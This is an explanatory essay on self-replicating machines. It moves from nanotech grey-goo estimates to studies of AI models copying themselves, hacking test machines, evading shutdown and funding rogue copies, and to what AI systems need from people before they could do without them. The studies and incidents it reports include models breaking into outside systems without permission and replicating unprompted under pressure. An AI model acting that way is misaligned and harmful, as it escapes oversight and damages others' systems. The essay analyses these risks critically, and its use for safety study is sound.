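Drexler estimated that a self-replicating machine, including several arms and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be more than 68 billion machines, and within a day they would weigh a ton, provided the supply of chemicals lasted.

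The high speed comes from the small size. Suppose a machine one metre long takes a year to build a copy of itself piece by piece. If the machine and all its pieces were a million times smaller and its arms moved at the same speed, each movement would cover a millionth of the distance, and the copy would take about 30 seconds. This scaling no longer applies when the pieces are single atoms, which can't be made smaller, so Drexler counted atoms instead.

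Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a replicator with two arms and a simple computer would need at least about 70 million atoms. He thought it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but the heat would make its sensors and other parts unreliable, and he considered that speed probably unachievable.

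| Replicator | Time to double | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's automated economy | 9 to 14 months | Model of an economy that does not exist |
| Fruit flies with plenty of food | About 2.5 days | Rough calculation for a living species |
| The fastest bacteria in ideal conditions | 15 to 20 minutes | Observation |
| Drexler's replicator | About 17 minutes | Calculation for an unbuilt machine |
| Freitas's smallest replicator | About 100 seconds | Calculation for an unbuilt machine |

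The figure for fruit flies assumes that each female leaves 50 daughters every two weeks. Flies are a useful comparison because they resemble robots much more than bacteria do. A fly has legs, wings, eyes and a brain, and it grows from an egg on rotting fruit. Physics therefore allows a population of complicated moving machines to double in days. But neither flies nor bacteria keep up these rates for long, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them.

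### Grey goo

Drexler warned in the same book that artificial replicators might escape these checks. A tough replicator that could consume almost any living thing might outcompete real bacteria, spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days. He called this the "gray goo problem" and thought a laboratory accident could cause it.

Freitas's paper was the first quantitative study of the scenario. Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon. A single replicator and its copies could convert all of it into more copies in about 109 doublings, which would take three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Freitas gets about two hours because he assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. NASA's planners made the same assumption for their lunar factories.

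Freitas then looked for anything that would slow this down. Rock contains far too little usable energy, so the replicators would have to consume living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. They might also run short of particular elements. Sulphur makes up 4–8% of the published designs but only 0.2% of the human body, which he uses to represent life in general. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, or a little over an hour. That would be a weak defence, since 109 doublings would still take only about five days, and a designer could use less sulphur.

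Distance is a stronger limit if the replicators start in one place. At a typical wind speed of 10 metres a second, they would take more than three weeks to drift to the other side of the world.

The most important limit in the paper is waste heat. Freitas expects building each kilogram of replicators to release about 100 megajoules. Beyond a certain total mass, replicators working at full speed would boil or burn the organisms they were consuming. From then on they could add only a fixed mass per day, so growth would become linear, as it does for a factory with a fixed supply of imported chips. Freitas calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. He took 4 °C to be roughly the amount of warming that climate scientists would notice immediately.

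This figure is probably too high. It implies that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, but elsewhere in the paper Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³. Half of the biosphere would already be gone by the last doubling, leaving about 5 × 10²² joules to release. At the same level of warming, that would take about two months. By his formula, the earlier doublings in the heat-limited period would together take about another two months, for a total of around four. People would still have time to notice, but much less to develop a defence.

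The limit also depends on how much heat the machines waste. If they released a thousand times less, the last doubling could take as little as about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Drexler has claimed that such efficiency is possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. He pointed out that enzymes, which have evolved for efficiency over a very long time, are far less efficient than this.

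Replicators could avoid producing noticeable heat by working very slowly, but they would then need many years to consume the biosphere. They would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of it each year just to outpace regrowth. Freitas thought that people could find them by regularly sampling soil, water and air.

One scenario that Freitas examined seems to contradict his conclusion that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in all of them. In it, airborne replicators run on sunlight, take their carbon from the air, and multiply until they block out the Sun. He estimated that this would take about two days if wind speed didn't slow their spread. Instruments available in 2000 would have detected the dimming only three and a half hours before the sky went dark. More sensitive dust monitors might detect the replicators much earlier, but somebody would have to develop and install those monitors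 beforehand. Freitas thought such replicators would be very difficult to build because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

All these figures are rough estimates for machines that nobody has fully designed. Freitas's paper still makes a good case against Drexler's fear of an accident. A replicator that could digest every kind of living thing would have to meet many complicated requirements at once, so he considered it highly unlikely to appear unless somebody built it deliberately.

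### Safeguards and fixed factories

Advocates of molecular manufacturing also proposed ways to make replicators safe. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation co-founded by Drexler, drafted guidelines in 1999 and 2000 with help from Freitas and Merkle. The main principle, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

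One safeguard is to build a replicator that carries no description of itself and acts only on instructions sent by a central transmitter. It has almost no closure of information, so it stops copying when the transmitter is off.

Another safeguard is to make the replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. This is stricter than Ellery's plan to make lunar factories depend on salt from Earth, because a factory could find traces of chlorine in lunar soil. An escaped replicator would have to make the synthetic compound itself, which might be possible if it were sufficiently versatile.

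The guidelines also discourage designs that can evolve. In organisms, many copying errors have little effect and a few are useful, so organisms can evolve by natural selection. The guidelines recommend encrypting the description so that any error scrambles all of it. A faulty copy would then fail completely instead of working slightly differently, so a replicator could not gradually lose its need for the vitamin. An engineer could still remove the requirement from the design.

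*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that people have always lived with replicators, including insects, bacteria and viruses, and have managed the risks successfully. This is only partly reassuring, because those organisms have predators, parasites and competitors that evolved alongside them, and a replicator made of unfamiliar materials might have none.

By 2004, Drexler thought "gray goo" had distracted people from more realistic dangers, and said he wished he had never used the term. That year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A machine that has to find food, move around and copy itself is needlessly complicated for making products. A desktop factory could do the job better, with specialised machines fixed in place and conveyors moving parts between them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating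 Machines* takes a similar view of medical devices. A factory can make them and a doctor can inject them, so they need not multiply inside a patient.

This is a convincing argument that manufacturers would have no commercial reason to build grey goo. It does not rule out rapid replication, because one desktop factory could still make another. Such factories could multiply exponentially, but they would have very little resource independence, because they couldn't move and would need somebody to supply electricity and purified chemicals. Phoenix and Drexler also accepted that runaway replicators are physically possible, so somebody might still build them on purpose. Drexler considered the use of nanotechnology in weapons a far greater problem than accidents.

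### A possible shortcut for AI

The safeguards depend on people controlling the transmitter and the supply of special chemicals. An AI system that ran the laboratory or factory might control both. If it were designing replicators to survive elsewhere, it would have no reason to include the safeguards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have long argued that a superintelligent AI would not need to wait for people to build millions of robots. In scenarios Yudkowsky has described, the AI designs microscopic replicators and gets people to carry out the first steps without knowing what they are making. He offers molecular machines as an example and expects the AI would think of something better.

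*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses a less specific version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks self-sufficient AI might first arrive by "leapfrogging" the robot economy. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

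Small replicators might not need the long supply chains that limit factories. Algae grow on sunlight, water, air and a few minerals, without bearings, lubricants or a lithography machine. If an AI system could design a similar replicator that also built useful equipment, the system would need far less from the existing economy.

The last condition is demanding because an AI system runs on computers, and a replicator that only makes more of itself supplies no chips and repairs no power stations. Freitas could keep his replicator small and fast partly because it did not have to make anything else. To operate without people, an AI system would need something more like the "egg machine" that the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined in a 1972 lecture. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his prediction that, with the right program, it would grow into an industrial complex that could build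 cities and power stations. The grey goo scenario and the shortcut to self-sufficiency therefore need different machines, since a simple replicator could do enormous damage without being able to keep an AI system running.

### Chemistry and experiments

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley denied that Drexler's assembler could work. He argued in 2001 that an arm made of atoms would be too thick to control every atom involved in a reaction (the "fat fingers" objection) and that the atoms it carried would stick to it (the "sticky fingers" objection). Drexler replied that his assembler had no such fingers and would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells.

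In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He argued that if Drexler's machines used something like enzymes, they could make only the kinds of things that living cells make, and that otherwise Drexler had to explain what chemistry they would use. Drexler maintained that machines could guide reactions mechanically without a liquid. Neither persuaded the other, and only a working device or a much more detailed design could settle the matter in Drexler's favour.

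Smalley's argument allows for small replicators, as long as they resemble cells. But if it is correct, the shortcut to self-sufficiency would be much harder, because a replicator limited to biological materials could not make silicon chips. The AI system would have to keep the existing chip industry running or learn to compute with something else.

In 2023, the blogger titotal examined the evidence for machines made of diamondoid, the diamond-like material in most of Drexler's and Freitas's calculations. He found that the research was mostly computer simulations and that laboratory work had made very little progress. This is good evidence that such machines are not close, but it is weaker evidence about what a far more capable researcher could achieve. A small, poorly funded field can also stall for reasons unrelated to physics.

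Defenders of the idea usually point to living cells. Bacteria are microscopic machines that gather materials, store their own instructions and copy themselves, so small replicators are possible. Freitas notes that, by biologists' estimates, the smallest viable cells have about the same mass as his smallest replicator. But the comparison gives less support to his other assumptions. His replicator would copy itself about ten times as fast as the fastest bacteria and digest almost any living material, whereas those bacteria each need particular food, temperature and acidity.

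Cells also provide little evidence about how long it would take to design a new kind of replicator. Evolution produced bacteria through an enormous number of trials, and even the xenobots were made by rearranging existing frog cells. An AI system might replace many trials with calculation, but it would still have to test its calculations, because molecules in a crowded, moving machine interact in many ways that a model might leave out. An error in one part can stop all the others, so a designer would probably need many rounds of building and testing, which fast thinking would do little to speed up.

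Cotra and Lee mostly debate robots, but they also disagree about how quickly AI could develop a new kind of replicator. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to build one, but he thinks it might need a new technological approach that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but are nowhere close to making a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Cotra thinks systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists might discover radically new technology much sooner.

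No existing system has that level of ability across experimental science, so there is no direct evidence about how quickly it would work. Until the first replicators were running, an AI system taking this route would depend on laboratories, chemical suppliers, and the people or robots that carried out its experiments. Anyone who controlled these could stop the work if they understood its purpose.

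## AI programs that copy themselves and obtain computing power

A program can copy itself into existing computer memory, whereas a lunar factory would first have to mine metals and a molecular replicator would have to gather atoms. One of the larger models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 16 minutes.

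In von Neumann's terms, the program is the description and the receiving computer is the constructor. If we count that computer as an input, the copy scores barely above one on Chirikjian's ratio, as did the robot that lacked only a fuse. The number of copies can grow quickly, but only while the program has more computers to use.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica of an AI system as one that includes the model's weights, the application code around them and the software environment in which both run. Models such as Claude and GPT normally run on servers that their developers control, and users never receive the weights. A program that calls one of these models over the internet can copy its own code, but every copy stops working if the developer blocks access. Open-weight models such as Qwen do not have this limitation because anyone can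 download the weights.

### The abilities that RepliBench tests

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. RepliBench divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computers, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping that copy running. Its 20 families of tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI ran the tests in a sealed-off environment and simulated outside services where possible.

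*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. Models did best on simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computers) and struggled more with installing copies and keeping access to the computers.

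AISI nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If replication took four steps and each worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 13% of the time. A model can often try again after a failure, but outside a test a failed attempt may alert someone. AISI therefore treats RepliBench mainly as a way to show that a model cannot replicate. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them.

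### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested the whole process of self-replication at once. At Fudan University in Shanghai, they let two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, run commands on a computer that held the models' own files. They told each model to create a running copy of itself on the same computer, which was powerful enough to run two copies, and then did not intervene.

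The system using Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and the one using Llama in five. With so few trials, the Llama system's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. Some of the failures were elementary. In one, the system set up a dummy program in place of the copy's model. In another, it shut down its own model as the possible cause of a conflict, which ended the trial.

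Pan and colleagues also had the models make chains of copies, and showed that a model could copy itself before a shutdown. For the shutdown test, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the model to replicate. The test shows that copying can defeat a shutdown command if somebody arranges it in advance, but it is not evidence that the model was trying to survive.

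The main criticism of the study is that its set-up removed most of the difficulty. Air and colleagues point out that the Fudan group's experiments gave the model access to the target computer from the start. The model also had access to its own weights and didn't have to pay for anything or avoid detection. The main experiment tested only one of the four abilities in RepliBench, installation, which a competent programmer could automate with an ordinary script.

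The study's title and conclusion therefore claim too much. Pan and colleagues wrote that the models had crossed a "red line" and warned of an AI species that would collude against people, but a program that starts a second copy on a computer its owner has provided does far less than that. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group defended its work as the first to test replication from end to end, whereas others had tested separate subtasks. This is a fair point about method, since a model can pass every subtask and still fail to combine them.

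### Copying between computers

In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the task harder. They told each model to find a way to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on a test network, then install a copy of an AI model there and start it running.

| Model doing the copying | Success rate | Average attempts per working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 18 |
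| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | No successes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 3 |

These rates leave out attempts in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures lowers its rate to 15%. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore measures how well successive Claude models can break into a computer and install another model.

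In one run, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a rented computer in Canada. It copied itself to a computer in the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. However, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three.

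A copy that can keep trying needs a much lower success rate to spread, because the number of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, this takes more than three attempts. Copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would leave time for at least 240 attempts. The ten-day figure is for intrusions in general, though, most of which probably don't involve moving a file as large as an AI model.

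Palisade also released a simulator that applies the measured success rates and copying times to an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation, which implies a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade called this an upper limit. Real targets have better defences, and a program would first have to find computers with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

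Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less alarming, because sending about 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every step would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of this size are routine where people work with AI models. Each side is probably right about some networks. A large transfer is easier to miss in a data centre, where most of the suitable chips are, than in an ordinary office.

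In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm around a small open-weight model. They released it on a more varied, isolated network of 33 machines, which they had set up with common security weaknesses. The worm worked out a new approach for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm relies on a fixed set of weaknesses that owners can fix to stop it. Over 15 seven-day runs, the AI worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

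Many of those copies were incomplete because only machines with suitable graphics chips could run the model. Copies on simpler devices had to send their questions to one of those machines. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long such a program would last on a monitored network.

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether cheap household devices could be enough for self-replication. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence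 in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think such replicators might take days to double in number. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that 15 Android TV boxes together could run a fairly large model, though slowly. It also mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices discovered in 2025.

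At 15 devices per copy, a network the size of Kimwolf would have room for 120,000 copies. A single copy would reach that number after about 17 doublings, or seven weeks if each doubling took three days. This assumes that nobody interferes and that every device is as useful as the ones in the test. Under those assumptions, even slow copying would produce a large number of copies within weeks.

### Whether a copy could pay for itself

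An AI program could obtain computing power by stealing or renting it. In 2024 METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without a person directing them. How far the agents could spread depends on how much money they could earn, how many copies they could run with it, and how hard it would be to shut them all down.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines the idea of an AI agent that funds itself, starts from the condition that the agent's expected revenue must cover its running costs, including computing, storage and transaction fees. At the prices Air and colleagues gave in May 2026, the single A100 chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy running continuously would cost about $730 to $1,460 a month. The larger Qwen model needs two H100 chips at a combined $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,650 to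 $5,840 a month.

Suppose a copy earns $3,000 a month. The small model would make a profit and the large one would lose money, so a more capable model has an advantage only if it also earns a good deal more. If copies pay a month's rent in advance and spend all their income on more copies, the population is multiplied each month by:

monthly revenue per copy ÷ monthly rent per copy

If each copy earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 in rent, the population doubles every month. One copy becomes 1,024 after ten months, and together they would then have to earn about $3.1 million a month to keep doubling. If they could get only $3 million a month in total from customers or victims, they could pay rent for at most 2,000 copies, however quickly the program could copy itself.

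Honest work would probably pay much less than this. Anyone can download Qwen and rent the same chip, so a customer has little reason to pay an agent $3,000 for work that costs $1,500 to do. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing, leaving no surplus for more copies. An agent with a better model, or one whose customers didn't know how cheap the work was, might make a profit for a time. Fraud and stolen computing power avoid this competition, and Anthropic's researchers mention a model that tricks people out of computing credits as one form replication could take.

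Renting also requires sellers who will deal with a program. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that such agents will depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. The paper considers designs in which each copy keeps all its income and others in which it shares some with the developer, so a person might deliberately release such an agent as a business. Sharing income would slow the agent's growth. If the copies in the example gave the developer half their income, they would only break even.

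### How hard it would be to shut down

An AI company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. If independent copies are running elsewhere, somebody has to find and disable every one, because any survivor can start copying itself again. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, their number doubles every three days, and a clean-up removes 99% of them. If the ten survivors kept multiplying at the same rate, there would be 1,000 again in about 20 days.

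Computer owners would fix the weaknesses that let the program in, and banks and hosting companies would learn to recognise its accounts. Copies on rented computers would be easier to remove than copies on stolen ones, since a few hosting companies could close many accounts at once. Copies on household devices would be harder to remove, because the devices might have thousands of owners, few of whom would know anything was wrong.

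Hiding also takes different skills from installing software. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies could do software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating what an adversary would do. This suggests that agents might be able to spread before they could stay hidden for long.

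A population of AI copies that people cannot eradicate might still do little harm. A thousand copies of a small model would occupy a thousand chips, a tiny share of the world's supply, and defenders could run better models on far more chips. Being unable to shut the copies down would be much more serious if they could gain money, influence or computing power faster than people could take it back.

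### Whether models try to replicate

In most of these tests, testers told the model to replicate. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested did so without a direct instruction, when they controlled a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses similar scenarios, one in which a model must balance a changing workload and another in which an automated process keeps shutting down the model's services.

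Such behaviour is hard to interpret. A human engineer would also start more copies of a program to cope with a heavy workload, so copying may just be a sensible way to do the job. A model that ignored a limit on how many copies it could make would be more worrying. But even without a drive to survive, a model could replicate too much because an ordinary task had a badly chosen goal.

Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 show that models can reach outside systems without permission during an assigned task. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies, and that three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations during internal testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic said its models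 already had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test prompt had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

The incidents are good evidence that a test environment can fail to contain a capable model, and that a model can do damage even when escape is not its goal. They are not evidence that a model can be self-sufficient, because a program that breaks into a company's computer gains only temporary use of a machine that the company bought, powers and can disconnect.

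### Whose computers the copies use

Every copy in the experiments depended on machines that people provided. The chain from Canada to India ran on machines from three hosting companies, and the worm ran on machines that the researchers had supplied. Even a program that spread to a million devices would depend on people for electricity, network maintenance and replacement hardware.

People could therefore stop any such program by cutting off enough of these supplies, but they need the same supplies. A hosting company could disconnect a few rented servers running the copies without much disruption. If the copies were spread across computers that hospitals, banks and power companies also used, switching off all those computers might do more damage than the program had done.

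## What AI systems need from people, and when that need might end

A program running on a stranger's computer depends on everyone who keeps that computer working, including power-station operators, electricians, truck drivers, quartz miners and the engineers who adjust lithography machines. If they all stopped work, most models would lose electricity long before they ran short of chips. How much AI needs people therefore depends partly on how long it has to keep running.

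### From the power station to the quartz mine

The table lists what a data centre needs. The last column gives rough estimates of how long most of its chips could keep running if people stopped doing the work in that row and everything else continued.

| What the data centre needs | What people do | What machines already do | How long it could do without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deliver fuel, repair turbines and power lines | Balance supply and demand from second to second | Hours to weeks |
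| Cooling | Replace pumps, treat water, clean filters | Adjust fans and the flow of water | Weeks to months |
| Working servers | Replace parts and cables, send boards back to the maker | Find faults and move work to spare servers | One to several years |
| New chips | Service the factory's tools, correct the process when chips come out faulty | Carry wafers between tools and process them | Years, perhaps decades |
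| Materials and factory tools | Mine, refine, build and install | Run chemical processes, drive some mining trucks | Longer than for new chips |
| Transport | Drive, load, crew ships, mend roads | Drive some taxis and port vehicles | As long as local stocks last |

A data centre's batteries typically last for minutes, and its diesel generators have fuel for a day or two. Gas and coal power stations need steady deliveries of fuel, and storms damage power lines. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could run for years, although dust and failing electronics would gradually reduce its output. If the cooling failed completely, the chips would overheat and shut down almost at once.

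Companies have automated much of the work of finding faults in servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models). The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers each day, and hardware caused 78% of them. To test their diagnostic tool, the researchers caused about 1,500 failures on smaller jobs. The tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time and otherwise narrowed the search to a few candidates.

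Some faults still needed an engineer. Numerical errors on seven of Meta's servers caused 37 interruptions, including cases where a chip returned wrong answers without reporting a problem. Tracing these errors took several hours to several days.

Software can remove a broken server from a job, but a person has to repair it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where software restarted most failed jobs automatically, but the speed of repairs depended mainly on when outside technicians could service the chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the supplier.

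Chip factories, or fabs, are among the most automated workplaces in the world. Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between tools in sealed boxes, and people seldom handle them. Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with Ajeya Cotra, assumes that fabs have already automated most routine jobs. The remaining workers deal with exceptions, such as a machine that breaks down at night or needs an unusual setting. Fabs also depend on people elsewhere who build their tools, purify their chemicals and mine the quartz for their silicon.

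A "lights-out" factory can run with no workers on the floor. The best-known example is a plant where the Japanese company FANUC has long used robots to assemble other robots, and which can run unattended for weeks. People still design the robots, maintain the equipment and deliver parts from other factories. Like the MIT robot that stacked ready-made modules, the plant assembles parts made elsewhere, though on a much larger scale. Its closure depends on what share of the parts it makes itself, and running without workers for a month doesn't raise that share.

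Factories around the world use millions of industrial robots, but nearly all repeat a narrow set of movements at a fixed station. Humanoid robots, which could in principle do a wider range of jobs, are much rarer. Cotra's impression in 2026 was that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands a year, and that these were "not very useful right now". Her figure is not a count of shipments, and it includes robots used for demonstrations as well as any that can do maintenance work.

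### How long chips would last without replacements

A common claim is that 9% of AI chips fail each year. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) attributes it to David Bader, a professor of data science, who puts the rate for ordinary processors at about 5%. If 9% of the surviving chips fail each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, the share still working after t years is 0.91^t. Of a million chips, 624,000 would still work after five years, half a million after a little more than seven, and 389,000 after ten.

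The 9% figure is probably a misreading, though. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces it to a 54-day period when Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times, or about nine times a year per 100 chips. But an interruption rarely means a dead chip, because most memory errors need only a restart.

Zeoli prefers replacement figures from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced 0.36% of their A100 chips a year and 0.82% of their newer H100s. These rates are based on only four A100 replacements and two H100 replacements, so the true rates could plausibly be as high as 1% and 3%.

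Older chips seem to have been less reliable, but the evidence conflicts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *SSH-Net* (2026) also analyses Titan but finds first failures in only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs over nearly seven years, or about 3.5% a year if every GPU had been in service throughout. The true rate was higher because many were installed late, but 30% a year is hard to reconcile with 78% of the GPUs having no recorded failure. The average of 2.8 years may cover only the GPUs that failed.

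| Evidence | What it counts | Yearly rate | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run | Interruptions caused by chips or their memory | 9% | 7 years |
| Delta, A100 chips | Chips replaced | 0.36% | About 190 years |
| Delta, H100 chips | Chips replaced | 0.82% | About 84 years |
| Titan, from *SSH-Net* | First serious errors | At least 3.5% | At most 20 years |
| Titan, from *GATE* | Average time to failure | About 26% | 2.3 years |
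| IBM, from *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures of any kind | 22–46% | 1 to 3 years |

Delta's figures suggest that seven years is too pessimistic an estimate for well-kept modern chips. They can't support a forecast of 190 years, because they cover less than two and a half years of use and chips eventually wear out. Google closed its last cloud service using P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Cloud companies have a financial interest in persuading investors that their hardware lasts, but customers can still rent A100s.

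Technicians maintained all of these chips. Without repairs, failures elsewhere in the server would put more chips out of use than failures of the chips themselves. Suppose that 1% of chips fail each year and that 20% of servers stop for some other reason, such as a dead power supply or a leaking cooling pipe. After three years, 97% of the chips would still work, but only about half would be in a working server. A robot could return many of the other working chips to use by moving chips or power supplies between broken servers, so even basic repair skills would greatly extend the life of the stock of chips.

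Whole-system failures also tend to start outside the chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's staff had never known a GPU error to bring down the entire machine. After one memory error, however, a server was out of use for 19 hours before it was reset, and another fault went unresolved for 17 days.

The failure rate also sets the minimum number of chips an AI population would have to make. To keep a million chips running, it would need to make 90,000 a year if 9% of them fail each year, but only 10,000 if 1% do. Durable chips therefore make independence easier by giving AI systems more time to build a chip industry and by allowing that industry to be smaller.

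### What Cotra means by self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra proposed a milestone she hoped would cause fewer arguments than "artificial general intelligence". The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them. The population must be able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

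The test depends on what exists in the world as well as on what AI can do. A system might be clever enough to run every power station and still fail, because people had kept those jobs and nobody had built enough robots to take over. Cotra regards this as a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work quickly once they can, so anyone who disagrees about that will give a different date.

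Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would need to maintain power lines, buildings and computers just to keep running. To grow, they might first make their software more efficient so that more copies could run on the same chips, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build data centres. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked these abilities.

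In a Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra described how a sector could approach the point of no longer needing people. It reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce at least some output without people, "parity" when losing the machines would slow the sector down more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra wrote that no major sector had reached even adequacy. Farms have far more machinery than they did in the Middle Ages, but if nobody could do farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand still.

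An industry that ran without people could still be too small to sustain the existing AI population. Suppose that there were a million chips, that 1% of them failed each year, and that an unstaffed industry made 1,000 new ones a year. The stock would shrink towards 100,000 chips, where 1,000 failures a year would match production. The AI population might survive at that size, but it would not meet Cotra's definition unless it later found a way to grow.

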